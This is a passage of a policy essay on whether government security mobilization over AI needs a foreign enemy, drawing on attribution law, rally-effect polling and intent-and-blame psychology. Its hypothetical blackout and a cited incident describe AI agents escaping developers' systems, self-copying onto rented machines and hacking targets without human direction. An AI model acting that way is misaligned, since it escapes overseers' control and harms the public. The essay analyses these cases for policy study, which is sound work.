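# Whether security mobilization over AI depends on a foreign adversary to blame

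## What does it mean to say that security mobilization needs an enemy?

Security mobilization is a rapid shift of money, legal powers and government agencies toward a threat that officials treat as a matter of national security. Governments do it in wars and after terrorist attacks. The United States also did it after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within a year, as *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts. A common explanation is that each episode had an enemy people could name. *War and strong states, peace and weak states?* (Desch, 1996) applied this idea to whole eras. It argued that the world wars and the cold war had increased the scope and cohesion of states, and that many states might stop growing or shrink a little once the competition eased.

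The explanation is worth testing on AI because an AI system can do serious harm without foreign involvement, such as when a company makes a mistake or software acts in ways that nobody ordered. If governments mobilize only against enemies, they may do little about such events, however bad they are.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks and uses tools with relatively little human intervention. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes both in similar terms. It sets no threshold of size or computing power for frontier AI, so the boundary moves as models improve. Agents matter most here because an agent with access to a control system can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does damage only if someone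 acts on it.

### One power failure, told three times

Suppose that on a January evening the power fails across several American states, leaving four million households without electricity for two days and killing thirty people. Investigators soon establish that AI agents sent the commands that opened breakers at dozens of substations. The versions of this hypothetical case differ only in who was behind the agents.

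If a foreign intelligence service had built them and used them to attack the grid, the president could respond in familiar ways, by naming the state, expelling its diplomats, imposing sanctions, and perhaps ordering the military's hackers to disable the servers the service used. Members of Congress would find it hard to vote against money for grid defense.

Now suppose the agents belonged to an American company whose engineers thought they were testing them on a simulated grid, but a setup error sent the commands to the real one. Regulators would open an inquiry, a congressional committee would summon the chief executive, and utilities and bereaved families would sue. A president could still call the failure a national security matter. But there would be no embassy to close and no one to deter militarily, and much of the argument would be about negligence and who pays.

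Suppose instead that nobody directed the agents. They had escaped from a developer's systems weeks earlier, copied themselves onto rented machines in several countries, and reached the substations while pursuing a goal that investigators cannot reconstruct. This is a loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, uses a stricter definition, under which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It judged that AI systems at the time could not yet pose that risk. By July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company with no human directing the intrusion, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), though defenders detected and repaired that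 breach.

If nobody had directed the agents, a government could pursue the developer, but its urgent job would be to find the machines running them. Many of those machines would be abroad, so it would need help from other governments, possibly including the rival it would have blamed in the intelligence-service story.

The closest test of this example is a set of four exercises by the research organization RAND, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players, some of them current or former officials, advised the president on a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. If China was responsible, they wanted an assertive response that would also preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if a rogue AI was, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to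 lock down networks. They considered these responses mutually exclusive. They also listed steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. The games lasted two hours and no player had to get a budget through Congress, so they are better evidence of what experienced people would favor than of what a government would manage to do.

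### Attribution in three senses

Attribution means finding who caused an event. Canada's statement on international law in cyberspace, reproduced by the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, distinguishes three kinds. Technical attribution is what the evidence shows about who did it. In public attribution, which Canada calls political, the government names a culprit. Legal attribution establishes who is responsible under the law, which in international law means connecting the act to a state.

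The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr points out in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* that a government may be sure who carried out a cyberattack and not publicly blame them, since international law does not oblige it to. President Obama privately warned Vladimir Putin about election interference in September 2016, and the United States first publicly named Russia that October. EU Cyber Direct's *Three tales of attribution in cyberspace* describes the decision whether to blame a state as often more political than legal.

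Technical attribution also has levels. Eichensehr distinguishes the machine that launched an attack, the individual who operated the machine, and the organization, if any, that directed the individual. In the intelligence-service story, investigators identify all three. In the story of the undirected agents, they may identify every machine, and even the model running on it, but find no operator and no one giving orders. Even excellent technical work could then leave the president with nobody to name. Legal responsibility might fall on the developer or on whoever rented out the servers, and courts could take years to decide which.

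The faulty test and the undirected agents are both events without an adversary, meaning harmful events that no foreign state or hostile group intended. The term covers a company's error, an accident and an AI system's own action. Someone may still be at fault in such an event. A negligent company is a culprit, and often an unpopular one, but it is domestic, and officials who licensed or bought its product may share the blame.

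### The claim as a chain

People who say that mobilization needs an enemy rarely spell out the mechanism. After an event, the government names a culprit, and the public and political leaders of both parties rally behind a response. That support yields legal powers and money, which officials use to reorganize agencies around the threat. Without a foreign culprit, this process could fail at any step.

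Mobilization could fail at the step of naming an enemy, because investigators may need months to find who is responsible, or may trace the harm to a machine. Herbert Lin's 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution explains why the question "Who (or what) is responsible?" matters so much in practice. Without an answer, victims struggle to stop the harm, nobody can punish those responsible, and deterrence suffers. Lin's "or what" leaves a little room for causes that are not people.

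Mobilization could fail for lack of support. Leaders hope partly for a rally effect, a short-lived rise in their public approval during a crisis, and survey research would have to show whether it appears without a foreign opponent. Elite support is a separate matter. Unlike a foreign intelligence service, an American AI company has government customers, investors, lobbyists and defenders in Congress. An attack from abroad doesn't guarantee unity either. Some countries have come out of foreign wars more divided than they went in, a few of them in civil war.

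The legal link is easier to examine because the texts are public. Congress's defense act for fiscal year 2019 authorized cyber operations against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if the president and the secretary of defense find that one of them is running a sustained campaign of cyberattacks on the United States. A similar finding about a company in California would not trigger this authority. Eichensehr cautions that such provisions may change little in practice, because presidents already claim wide power to use the armed forces on their own authority.

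The law on the power grid works differently. Under the U.S. Code, once the president identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing, the energy secretary may issue emergency orders to utilities without notice or a hearing. The orders last up to 15 days and can be renewed. The definition covers malicious electronic acts, physical attacks and geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the sun. It doesn't mention nationality, so the intelligence service would qualify, and so would a domestic criminal. The engineers with their faulty test probably would not, because they meant no harm. Whether the undirected agents qualify depends on whether software can commit a "malicious act", which the statute does not define. Even if they don't, a government may still be able to act, because other emergency powers over utilities do not require malice. By including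 solar storms, Congress gave the executive a drastic power to respond to events that nobody causes, which shows that lawmakers can provide for such harm when they think about it in advance.

The last link, reorganization, depends on having an obvious agency to build up. The military and the intelligence services handle hostile states, and they have staff, budgets and allies in Congress. If AI agents were loose in the power grid, it would be unclear whether the Energy Department, the cybersecurity agency, the Commerce Department or the FBI was responsible, and a dispute over who leads could use up the months when support was strongest.

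### Three versions of the claim

The claim that security mobilization needs an enemy can mean at least three things, and people switch between them. The necessity claim is that governments do not mobilize without an enemy. The likelihood claim is that an enemy makes mobilization more likely or faster, though it can happen without one. The form claim is that a bad enough shock produces a large response with or without an enemy, and having an enemy determines only the form of that response.

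If "security" meant "against an enemy", the necessity claim would be true by its wording. The definition at the start of this section avoids that problem because it depends on how officials treat the threat, and they can treat a failing grid or a runaway program as a national security matter even when there is no enemy. A large, fast response that officials describe as product safety is a harder case. Strictly, it is not security mobilization, so a defender of the necessity claim could set it aside, while a defender of the form claim would call it the best evidence available. The fair procedure is to record every rapid shift of money, powers and agencies, and to note separately whether officials called it security.

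The table shows what to expect under each claim after an event with no adversary, compared with an equally harmful event caused by a foreign state.

| | Necessity claim | Likelihood claim | Form claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Inquiries and hearings at the usual pace | A rapid shift in some cases, often later or only after repeated harm | About as fast |
| Money | Repair and relief, little else | New money, but less of it or later | Similar sums, for inspection, repair and safety research instead of weapons and intelligence |
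| Agency in charge | The existing regulator and the courts | A security agency takes the lead less often | A civilian regulator or emergency agency instead of the military or intelligence services |
| New legal powers | None on security grounds | Some, narrower and later | As many, but over companies (licensing, reporting, liability) instead of foreign states (sanctions, export controls, force) |
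| Duration | Attention lapses with the news | Shorter on average | As long or longer |

The likelihood claim's entries on the agency in charge and on duration are loose inferences, because the claim is mostly about whether and when governments act. The form claim's entry on duration rests on the argument that an inspectorate or a licensing rule does not depend on how a rival behaves, so it can outlast the quarrel that would have sustained a military program. Under the necessity claim, mobilization does depend on an enemy, so it should shrink when the enemy fades, much as Desch expected after the cold war.

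The claims also differ in how easy they are to refute. One clear case of rapid, large mobilization with no enemy would refute the necessity claim, but testing the likelihood claim requires comparing events of similar harm, and such pairs are scarce. One early comparison runs against the likelihood claim. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) contrasts the muted response to a Chinese state group's use of AI for hacking, which became public in November 2025, with the alarmed letters that followed break-ins by American companies' models in 2026. But letters fall far short of mobilization, and the newsletter's own guess is that the later events drew a stronger response partly because the AI companies stressed their importance. The form claim would be weakened if events without an adversary regularly led to less money and fewer powers than comparable events with one, and not merely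 to different kinds of funding and powers.

The necessity claim and the form claim are hard to tell apart when officials bring a foreign rival into an event that the rival did not cause, and mobilization follows. Defenders of the necessity claim will say that the government had to find an enemy before it could act, while defenders of the form claim will say that it was going to act anyway and that invoking the rival only directed the money toward the Pentagon. The order of events is the best available evidence for deciding between them. If budgets, orders and new offices were already under way before anyone mentioned the rival, the rival did not prompt them.

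## Does public support for leaders rise only against a foreign enemy?

Social scientists have measured public support for longer than any other step between a shock and a reorganized government. In the United States they mostly use the approval rating, the share of people who tell pollsters they approve of the job the president is doing. Ratings sometimes jump in a crisis, which is known as the rally effect. If this happened only after an attack by a foreign state, a president dealing with a company's faulty test or with runaway AI agents would have to seek money and legal powers without that extra support.

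John Mueller, an American political scientist, introduced the phrase "rally round the flag" to the field in 1970. He studied about 300 Gallup polls, from the start of Truman's presidency in 1945 to the end of Lyndon Johnson's in January 1969, and used regression analysis to separate the effects of time in office, economic slumps, war and major international events on a president's popularity. He counted an event only if it was international, directly involved the United States and particularly the president, and was "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused".

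An international event does not have to involve an enemy. Mueller's list included military interventions such as the Korean War and major developments in ongoing wars, but also Soviet-American summits, diplomatic initiatives such as the Truman Doctrine, and startling new technology. Sputnik was on it, though Eisenhower's approval did not rise after the launch. Mueller left out domestic events because he thought riots, strikes and scandals were at least as likely to divide the country as to unite it. That was a reasonable guess, but it means nobody can use the list to test whether a domestic shock produces a rally. Many later researchers also left out domestic events, because they started from catalogs of wars and military disputes.

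### Patriotism, silence and blame

Mueller's own explanation was patriotism. When a crisis turns attention abroad, people see the president as the head of the nation rather than as a party politician. Whether an event without an adversary would have this effect depends on whether people feel it happened to the whole country. A pandemic might qualify, or a solar storm that blacked out a dozen states. A company's faulty test probably would not, because the company is as much a part of the nation as the households it cut off. AI agents that nobody directed are hard to classify, because some people would see them as invaders and others as a defective American product.

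Other political scientists, including Richard Brody and Catherine Shapiro, put more weight on what opposition politicians do. Baum's *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon* summarizes their argument. In the first days of a foreign crisis, the administration is the main source of information and its opponents say little, so journalists have no quarrel to report and the public hears mostly that the president is in charge. The rally fades once opponents start to criticize the administration.

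On this account, a rally doesn't require an enemy, only a reason for the opposition to keep quiet, and an attack from abroad is a strong one. After a company's faulty test, opposition leaders would have good reason to speak up, for instance about who let the company near the grid and whose campaigns it had funded. The company would also hold most of the evidence, so the White House could not control the story for long. On this account too, the company's error should produce a smaller rally than the foreign attack. But if the opposition stood with the president anyway, the rally could be large. Baum argues that such support is unusually influential because it is rare enough to be news and the opposition's own voters find it credible.

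Some researchers expect approval to fall after a disaster. *The early COVID-19 pandemic and democratic attitudes* describes "blind retrospection", the idea that people turn against whoever is in office when bad things happen, even things no politician could control. Proponents of the idea cite droughts, college sports defeats, and a run of shark attacks in 1916 that they believe cost Woodrow Wilson support. A milder version holds that voters can sensibly judge how a leader responded to a disaster even if the leader did not cause it. Either kind of judgment could well follow an AI accident, especially if the government had bought the system or waived a rule for it.

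### How big the famous rallies were

The largest rally on record followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Hetherington and Nelson (2003) report in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* that George W. Bush's approval in the Gallup poll rose from 51% on September 10 to 86% on September 15 and 90% a week later, the highest rating any president had reached. The rally also lasted longer than any other that pollsters had recorded. Four other well-known rallies were smaller, and in all four, approval returned to about where it had started.

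| Crisis | Approval before | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 (Kennedy) | 61% | 76% in December | 61% by June 1963 |
| Seizure of the Tehran embassy, 1979 (Carter) | 38% | 61% | Back to its old level by November 1980 |
| Gulf War, 1991 (George H. W. Bush) | 59% | 89% in February | 61% in October |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 (George W. Bush) | 51% | 90% | 68% in November 2002 |
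| Killing of Osama bin Laden, 2011 (Obama) | 45% | 53% | 45% by mid-July |

The size of a rally depends on how one measures it. Hetherington and Nelson give the previous record as 18 points, at the start of the Gulf War, although Carter gained 23 points in 1979. Presumably they counted the jump between successive polls, whereas Carter's rating climbed over several weeks.

Pearl Harbor is the obvious comparison for 2001, since Japan's surprise attack also killed thousands of people on American soil. Yet Franklin Roosevelt's approval rose only 12 points, from 72% to 84%. Baum argues that a president can gain approval only from people who don't already approve. Most of a president's own party approves in ordinary times, so the gains have to come mainly from the opposition party and independents, especially those who disapprove only mildly. Roosevelt had few such people left to win over. Baum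 tested this reasoning on 834 Gallup polls and all the major American uses of force from 1953 to 1998, and found that different groups rally to different degrees depending on political and economic circumstances.

This ceiling seems to explain only part of the difference. Roosevelt gained 12 of the 28 points available to him, or about two-fifths, while Bush gained 39 of 49, or four-fifths. The two presidents faced comparable attacks by foreign enemies but got quite different responses, even after allowing for where each started.

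### The ordinary foreign crisis

The famous cases drew attention because their rallies were large, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Baker and Oneal (2001), in *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?*, avoided this problem by studying all 193 militarized disputes that involved the United States between 1933 and 1992. On average, the uses of force brought small rallies that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Oneal's work over the years has favored the view that rallies depend on opinion leaders, using measures such as the number of *New York Times* headlines about a crisis and whether both parties backed the president.

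Outside the United States, the average effect of a militarized dispute on support for leaders may even be negative. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, analyzed 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries, covering 46 militarized disputes. Natural experiments like these typically compare people who happened to be interviewed just before an event with people interviewed just after it. Seo and Horiuchi found that the disputes lowered support for national leaders on average, though the drop was smaller in some circumstances.

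"Militarized disputes" include many minor threats and clashes that most voters barely notice, so these averages understate the effect of an attack like Pearl Harbor. Leaders also choose many of the disputes, and voters may punish a leader for picking a fight but not for being attacked. Still, the results are evidence against the view that a foreign opponent is enough to produce a rally. The review article *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* similarly concludes that only wars, or spectacular events such as a very large terrorist attack, consistently produce sizable rallies.

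American politics may also have changed since 2001. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026) discusses how partisan division affects foreign policy. Myrick (2021) tested whether foreign threats bring Republicans and Democrats together. One test used software to guess a speaker's party from the wording of congressional speeches about a foreign country. If crises united the parties, the guesses should have been less accurate during them. Across 71 crises since 1873, the drop in accuracy was small and inconsistent, and came mostly from crises before 1940.

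Myrick then compared Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of the president in 1,457 Gallup surveys between 1953 and 2012. The gap narrowed during a crisis, but by the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of the narrowing had gone and the rest was statistically insignificant. Election years widened the gap by more than crises narrowed it. Finally, Myrick gave some of 2,500 American adults material from the intelligence agencies about the threat from China. Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes toward China moved closer together on some measures, though not all, but the two groups felt no warmer toward each other.

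After American strikes on Venezuela and the capture of its president in January 2026, a Reuters poll put Donald Trump's approval at 42%, up from 41% before, a change within the normal noise of polling. Nearly three months into the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran a few weeks later, a majority of Americans disapproved of how Trump had handled it, according to *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026). Washington started both operations, so they are weak evidence of how Americans would react to a foreign attack on their own power grid. But they suggest that a president cannot count on a rally just by pointing to an adversary.

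Terrorist attacks are closer to that case, because the victims did not choose them. Godefroidt, in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, pooled 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. Terrorism was associated with greater support for leaders and the nation, but the average correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in that support. Much of this small effect seems to come from the surge in support for Bush after September 11. Godefroidt also found almost no research on attacks by people other than Islamists, so there is little evidence on whether the attacker's identity matters.

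Few of Europe's many deadly terrorist attacks were followed by a rise in public support for leaders. In *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*, Nägel, Nivette and Czymara looked for every fatal jihadist attack that happened while the European Social Survey, a recurring poll that also covers Israel, was interviewing people in the country attacked. They measured trust in institutions, which is steadier than approval of one politician, so they may have missed some short rises in support. Trust rose slightly and briefly after the murder of the filmmaker Theo van Gogh in the Netherlands in 2004 and after the *Charlie Hebdo* massacre in France in 2015. It barely moved after the truck attack on a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, and it fell after the bombing of a Moscow airport in 2011. Van Gogh's killer was born in Amsterdam and the *Charlie Hebdo* gunmen in Paris, so neither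 of the European attacks followed by a rise in trust was carried out by foreigners, though the attackers' ideology had foreign connections.

### COVID-19

The pandemic is the best test of whether a rally needs an enemy, because it hit many countries at once and nobody intended it. Yam et al. (2020), in *The rise of COVID-19 cases is associated with support for world leaders*, tracked approval ratings through the first 120 days of 2020 and found that they rose as cases did. The leaders they studied gained 14 points on average, and American governors gained between 15 and 20. Yam et al. concluded that the rally effect extends beyond conflict between groups.

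Governors' performance seems to have mattered surprisingly little at first. Joshua Conrad Jackson, one of the researchers, told UNC-Chapel Hill (2020) that neither testing rates nor success in flattening the infection curve affected how much support governors gained. Democratic and Republican states each rallied as much to governors of the other party as to their own. Support rose less in states with a history of natural disasters, perhaps because people there were used to emergencies. If the same holds for other hazards, a public that had already been through several AI accidents would rally less after the next one.

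Not every leader gained support during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Political Consequences of COVID-19 and Media Framing in South Korea* notes that approval rose in Italy, where the death toll was exceptionally high, and in South Korea, where the ruling party won a landslide, but slipped in Japan and held roughly steady for Trump. UNC-Chapel Hill describes Trump's gains as modest compared with those of other leaders. In the experiments in *Did the COVID-19 pandemic help or hurt Donald Trump's political fortunes?*, reminding Democrats of the pandemic either left their support for Trump unchanged or reduced it.

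A missing enemy can't explain why Trump gained so little support, because the governors had no enemy either and did well. The idea that leaders gain support when their opponents stay quiet fits better. Trump had loud critics from early on, while many governors could present themselves as managers of a local emergency. But this is a guess, since none of these studies measured how much criticism each governor received.

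A defender of the necessity claim could reply that the coronavirus served as the enemy. Emmanuel Macron told the French in March 2020 that they were at war, and Trump spoke of an "invisible enemy" and a "Chinese virus". This reply has some merit, but accepting it means giving up most of the claim. If a virus counts as an enemy, then an enemy doesn't have to be a state or a person, or have intentions, and escaped AI agents would fit the description better than a virus does.

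A more troublesome reply is that people may have been approving of a policy. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* describes research in which trust in government rose during the first weeks of lockdown in Denmark and New Zealand. It also cites a study of several European countries that suggested people judged the lockdowns to be good and necessary. If so, governments acted first and approval followed because they had acted, so public support need not come before reorganization.

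The rallies faded, some sooner than others. Australia's prime minister was still popular months later, when Trump's rating had dipped with the second wave of cases. In Britain, trust in government and the feeling of national unity had returned to about their earlier levels by September 2020, according to a British Academy report reviewed in *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*. Half a year is not much shorter than Kennedy's rally after the missile crisis, so the lack of a foreign enemy does not seem to have made these rallies unusually short.

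### Attackers from inside the country

Attacks by domestic terrorists and mass murderers can show whether the enemy has to be foreign, but not how people respond to an accident, because the attackers intend harm. In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh, an American army veteran who hated the federal government, bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Bill Clinton's approval rose afterwards. The teaching site HippoCampus lists the bombing beside September 11 as an example of Americans rallying to a president, but it gives no figures, and nobody puts Clinton's gain close to George W. Bush's after September 11.

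Norway had a comparable shock on July 22, 2011, when Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian right-wing extremist, murdered 77 people, most of them at a youth camp of the governing Labour Party. Norwegians reported more trust in their institutions and in one another than before the attacks, and Labour jumped in the polls. Most of Labour's gain was gone by the local elections that September, when the party did only slightly better than four years earlier. In 2012 an official commission strongly criticized the authorities' preparations and the police response, and in 2013 the government lost office. This rally was unusual because the killer had targeted the governing party, and sympathy for the victims would have helped Labour whatever people thought of its leaders.

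Barack Obama's approval rating rose from 50% to 56% after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, and the rise was over by mid-January. Obama had won reelection five weeks before the shooting, which could account for some of the rise. It was about as large as the rise after Osama bin Laden's death, which involved a clear foreign enemy.

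So a foreign enemy is not necessary for a rally in approval ratings, and often fails to produce one. None of the domestic cases matched the scale of the 2001 rally, though. The claim that an enemy makes a rally more likely still has modest support, because the largest American rallies all followed foreign events. But those events included the deadliest and most dramatic ones, and there are too few of them to separate the effect of the enemy from the effect of the event's scale.

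### Approving of a leader and granting new powers

Gallup asks people whether they approve of the job the president is doing, not whether they would accept more surveillance or higher taxes. People can admire a leader and still reject the leader's program, so a jump in approval is not necessarily permission to act. The big rally of 2001 did come before large new security institutions. But Winston Churchill's approval never fell below 78% during the war, and in 1945 the British voted out the Conservatives in favor of Labour and a welfare state.

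People can also want tougher policies without rallying behind a leader. Godefroidt measured the two responses separately. Terrorism had an average correlation of 0.09 with rallies and 0.13 with what the article calls political conservatism, which includes support for military retaliation and willingness to trade civil liberties for security. *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes* (Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, 2022) uses data from Britain, where thousands of voters a day were already entering their opinions into an online tool for choosing a party when terrorists attacked London Bridge in 2017 and 2019. Both attacks increased support for restrictive security policies. The 2019 attacker was born in England, so the public wanted stricter measures even without a foreign state to blame.

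It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A voter who wants harsher sentences for terrorists will probably never meet the people punished. After an AI accident, the equivalent measures would fall on companies whose products the voter may use at work every day, and the drawbacks of inspections or delayed releases would be easier to see. Support for spending is a separate question, because respondents can endorse a new government power without giving anything up, but spending has to be funded.

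Even clear public support for a specific measure may not be enough to pass it. After Sandy Hook, polls found that about nine in ten Americans favored background checks on more gun sales. In April 2013 a bill to require them got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The gun lobby had organized against it, and most of the bill's supporters were not going to choose a senator on that issue alone. After an AI accident, a bill to license developers could face the same difficulty.

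## Why does deliberate harm move people more than an accident?

Pearl Harbor and the COVID-19 pandemic differed in many ways besides intent, so comparing how the public rallied after each shows little about the effect of intent. Psychologists can isolate that effect by describing the same injury to everyone in an experiment, telling some participants that it was deliberate and others that it was an accident, and comparing their answers.

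A foreign enemy may matter because people judge a harm as worse if someone meant it, even when the injury is identical. They then look for someone to punish. They also expect a deliberate attacker to strike again, whereas an accident seems to be over once the repairs are done. If so, a foreign attack on the power grid should produce stronger public demands for punishment and protection than an equally deadly software error. The evidence is strong for the harsher judgment, good for the desire to punish, and mostly indirect for the fear of a second attack.

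### The same injury, with and without intent

People judge intended harm more severely than accidental harm, a difference Cushman (2015) ranks among the oldest and most reliable findings in moral psychology. Kupfer (2020) describes a comparison of eight small-scale and two Western societies, in which people in all but one judged intentional harms such as theft more severely than accidental ones.

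People can judge deliberate harm far more harshly than accidental harm. Participants in *Moral contamination* read about someone who knocked a child to the ground and broke the child's arm. On average, they rated the immorality of this at 6.1 if the person did it on purpose and 0.6 if not. The difference is more than four standard deviations, and 0.8 is usually considered large. But hardly anyone considers clumsiness immoral, so asking whether an act was immoral is close to asking whether it was intentional.

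In *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants supported an average punishment severity of 54.5 for deliberately hurting a person and 21.4 for doing so by accident. They also supported harsher punishment for deliberately damaging an object (37.1) than for accidentally hurting a person.

Intent can change how much damage people think an event did, even though damage can be counted. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, psychologists at Princeton, tested this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). In their first experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost employees part of their pay. Some read that he had done it deliberately to make employees work harder for future profits, and others that he had made a mistake. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but people who read that it was deliberate thought the cut did more damage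 to the employees and their families.

Another experiment involved a town with a water shortage. Participants saw the costs one at a time, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total, which was $2,862. *A Blame Bias Distorts Our Judgment* (Moyer, 2016) reports that people who thought the cause was innocent guessed $2,753 on average, while people who believed a man had diverted the water on purpose guessed $5,120, nearly 80% too much. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* adds that the bias persisted when the researchers paid for accuracy. It also persisted when participants could enter punitive damages separately, so they weren't just using the total to express disapproval.

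Ames and Fiske attributed the inflated totals to a wish to blame. In their data, intent no longer affected the estimates once they controlled for how strongly participants wanted to blame someone. In a second paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they also measured how much effort people put into blaming and for how long. Ames and Fiske warned that society may spend more on intentional harms than on accidents and natural events that do more damage.

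The original experiments were small and their harms hypothetical, but other teams have since found the same tendency elsewhere. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* is a useful test because lawyers write many of the rules that follow a disaster. Judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated the severity of harms from 1 to 9. All three groups rated deliberate harms as more severe than accidental ones, even though the researchers had matched the two for seriousness. The effect size, eta squared, was 0.51, and researchers usually call 0.14 large. The judges and attorneys rated deliberate harms about as severely as people without legal training did, but they rated accidental harms as less severe, so their gap was wider.

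Good intentions can make a harm look smaller. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants rated the harm of cultural appropriation at an average of 4.5 when the person's intent was negative, 3.0 in a control group and 2.3 when the intent was positive. If an American company's engineers blacked out several states while running a safety test, the company might benefit from similar leniency, at least at first.

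There is less support for the last step, the expectation of another attack. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, argue that people judge character to predict how someone will behave in other situations, and that they rely heavily on intentions when judging it. The paper cites research in which people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, though they considered neither request wrong. This fits the idea that people expect an attacker to strike again, but doesn't test it, and people may not reason about states as they do about individuals.

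People often have good reason to expect an attacker to strike again. Unlike a solar storm, an attacker can study new defenses and choose another target, so spending more on deliberate threats can be reasonable even if the first attack did modest damage. But accidents involving AI can also recur. If a fault in a widely used model caused a blackout, every copy of the model would have the same fault, and escaped agents could keep sending commands until someone found the machines running them.

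The culprits in these experiments were a chief executive, a man who diverted water and a person who knocked over a child. The findings are good evidence that people respond to intent, but since none of the culprits was foreign, they give no reason to think the person responsible has to come from abroad.

### Terrorism and climate change

In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied similar ideas to national policy, asking why Americans supported significant steps against terrorism after September 11 but were relatively indifferent to climate change. He proposed that people weigh costs and benefits intuitively, and that several habits of mind distort their judgment. They overestimate a risk if examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). They focus on how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely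 it is. They feel outrage, and they care more about the near future than about later decades.

Only outrage depends directly on having someone to blame. An attack by hijackers is also easier to picture than a slow rise in average temperature, and its victims are already dead. Sunstein added in a later newspaper column, *Why the apathy on climate change?*, that climate change is gradual and doesn't produce anger or disgust. He also listed doubts about the science, economic self-interest and the difficulty of reaching an international agreement. Cutting emissions raises the price of things people buy every week and threatens whole industries, whereas counterterrorism is paid for from the federal budget, where people notice the cost less.

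The two problems differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much intent matters. Sunstein gives a counterexample in the same column. Ozone depletion had no more of a villain than climate change does, but he notes that mobilizing public attention was easier because people feared a huge rise in skin cancer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals responsible.

A blackout caused by AI agents would resemble terrorism in most of the ways Sunstein lists. It would be sudden and easy to picture, and it would kill people immediately. Whether it caused outrage would depend on the developer's conduct. Warnings about what AI agents might do in a few years are more like warnings about climate change. Sunstein thought Americans would support costly action on climate if a salient incident convinced them they had much to gain fairly soon, and the same could be true of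 AI.

An enemy does not sustain public concern indefinitely, either. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) cites polling by Herron and Jenkins-Smith in which almost 50% of Americans strongly agreed in 2001 that government must stop terrorism even if it intrudes on some people's rights and privacy. Only 30% strongly agreed in 2003, although al-Qaeda was still at large.

### Changing the culprit in a cyberattack

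In several survey experiments, political scientists have had people read about a cyberattack and varied the culprit. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler had 2,025 Americans choose between pairs of scenarios. In one, for example, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible, and in the other, 40% certain that it was Britain. The scenarios also differed in the kind of retaliation proposed and the risk of escalation.

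Support for retaliation fell as certainty about who was responsible fell. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) reports that the authorities needed to be about 60% certain to win public support for a response. People gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than rivals, so the threshold varied with the suspect. This distinction mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

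Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) argue that when a state can plausibly deny an attack, retaliation becomes more likely but milder. An earlier survey experiment, *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), found that the certainty and timing of attribution affected support for retaliation more than any other factor it varied. It also found high support whatever the scale of the attack, which conflicts with other results. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, for example, 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched television news reports of attacks on critical infrastructure, and only deadly cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation. The researchers found that anger linked the reports to that support.

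Another experiment tested what people are willing to call terrorism, a label that can allow the use of counterterrorism powers. For *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023) surveyed 3,036 people in the same three countries. Each respondent classified seven incidents, which the researchers built by combining details at random, a method called a conjoint experiment. Because the details vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the answers.

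| Detail of the incident | Compared with | Change in the chance that people call it cyberterrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown culprit | A foreign country | −8.7 points |
| Individual hacker | A foreign country | −7.3 points |
| Unaffiliated group of hackers | A foreign country | −4.1 points |
| Unknown motive | Revenge | −3.1 points |
| Aim of overthrowing the government | Revenge | +6.7 points |
| Major explosion | No damage | +5.4 points |
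| Stolen personal data made public | No damage | +9.0 points |

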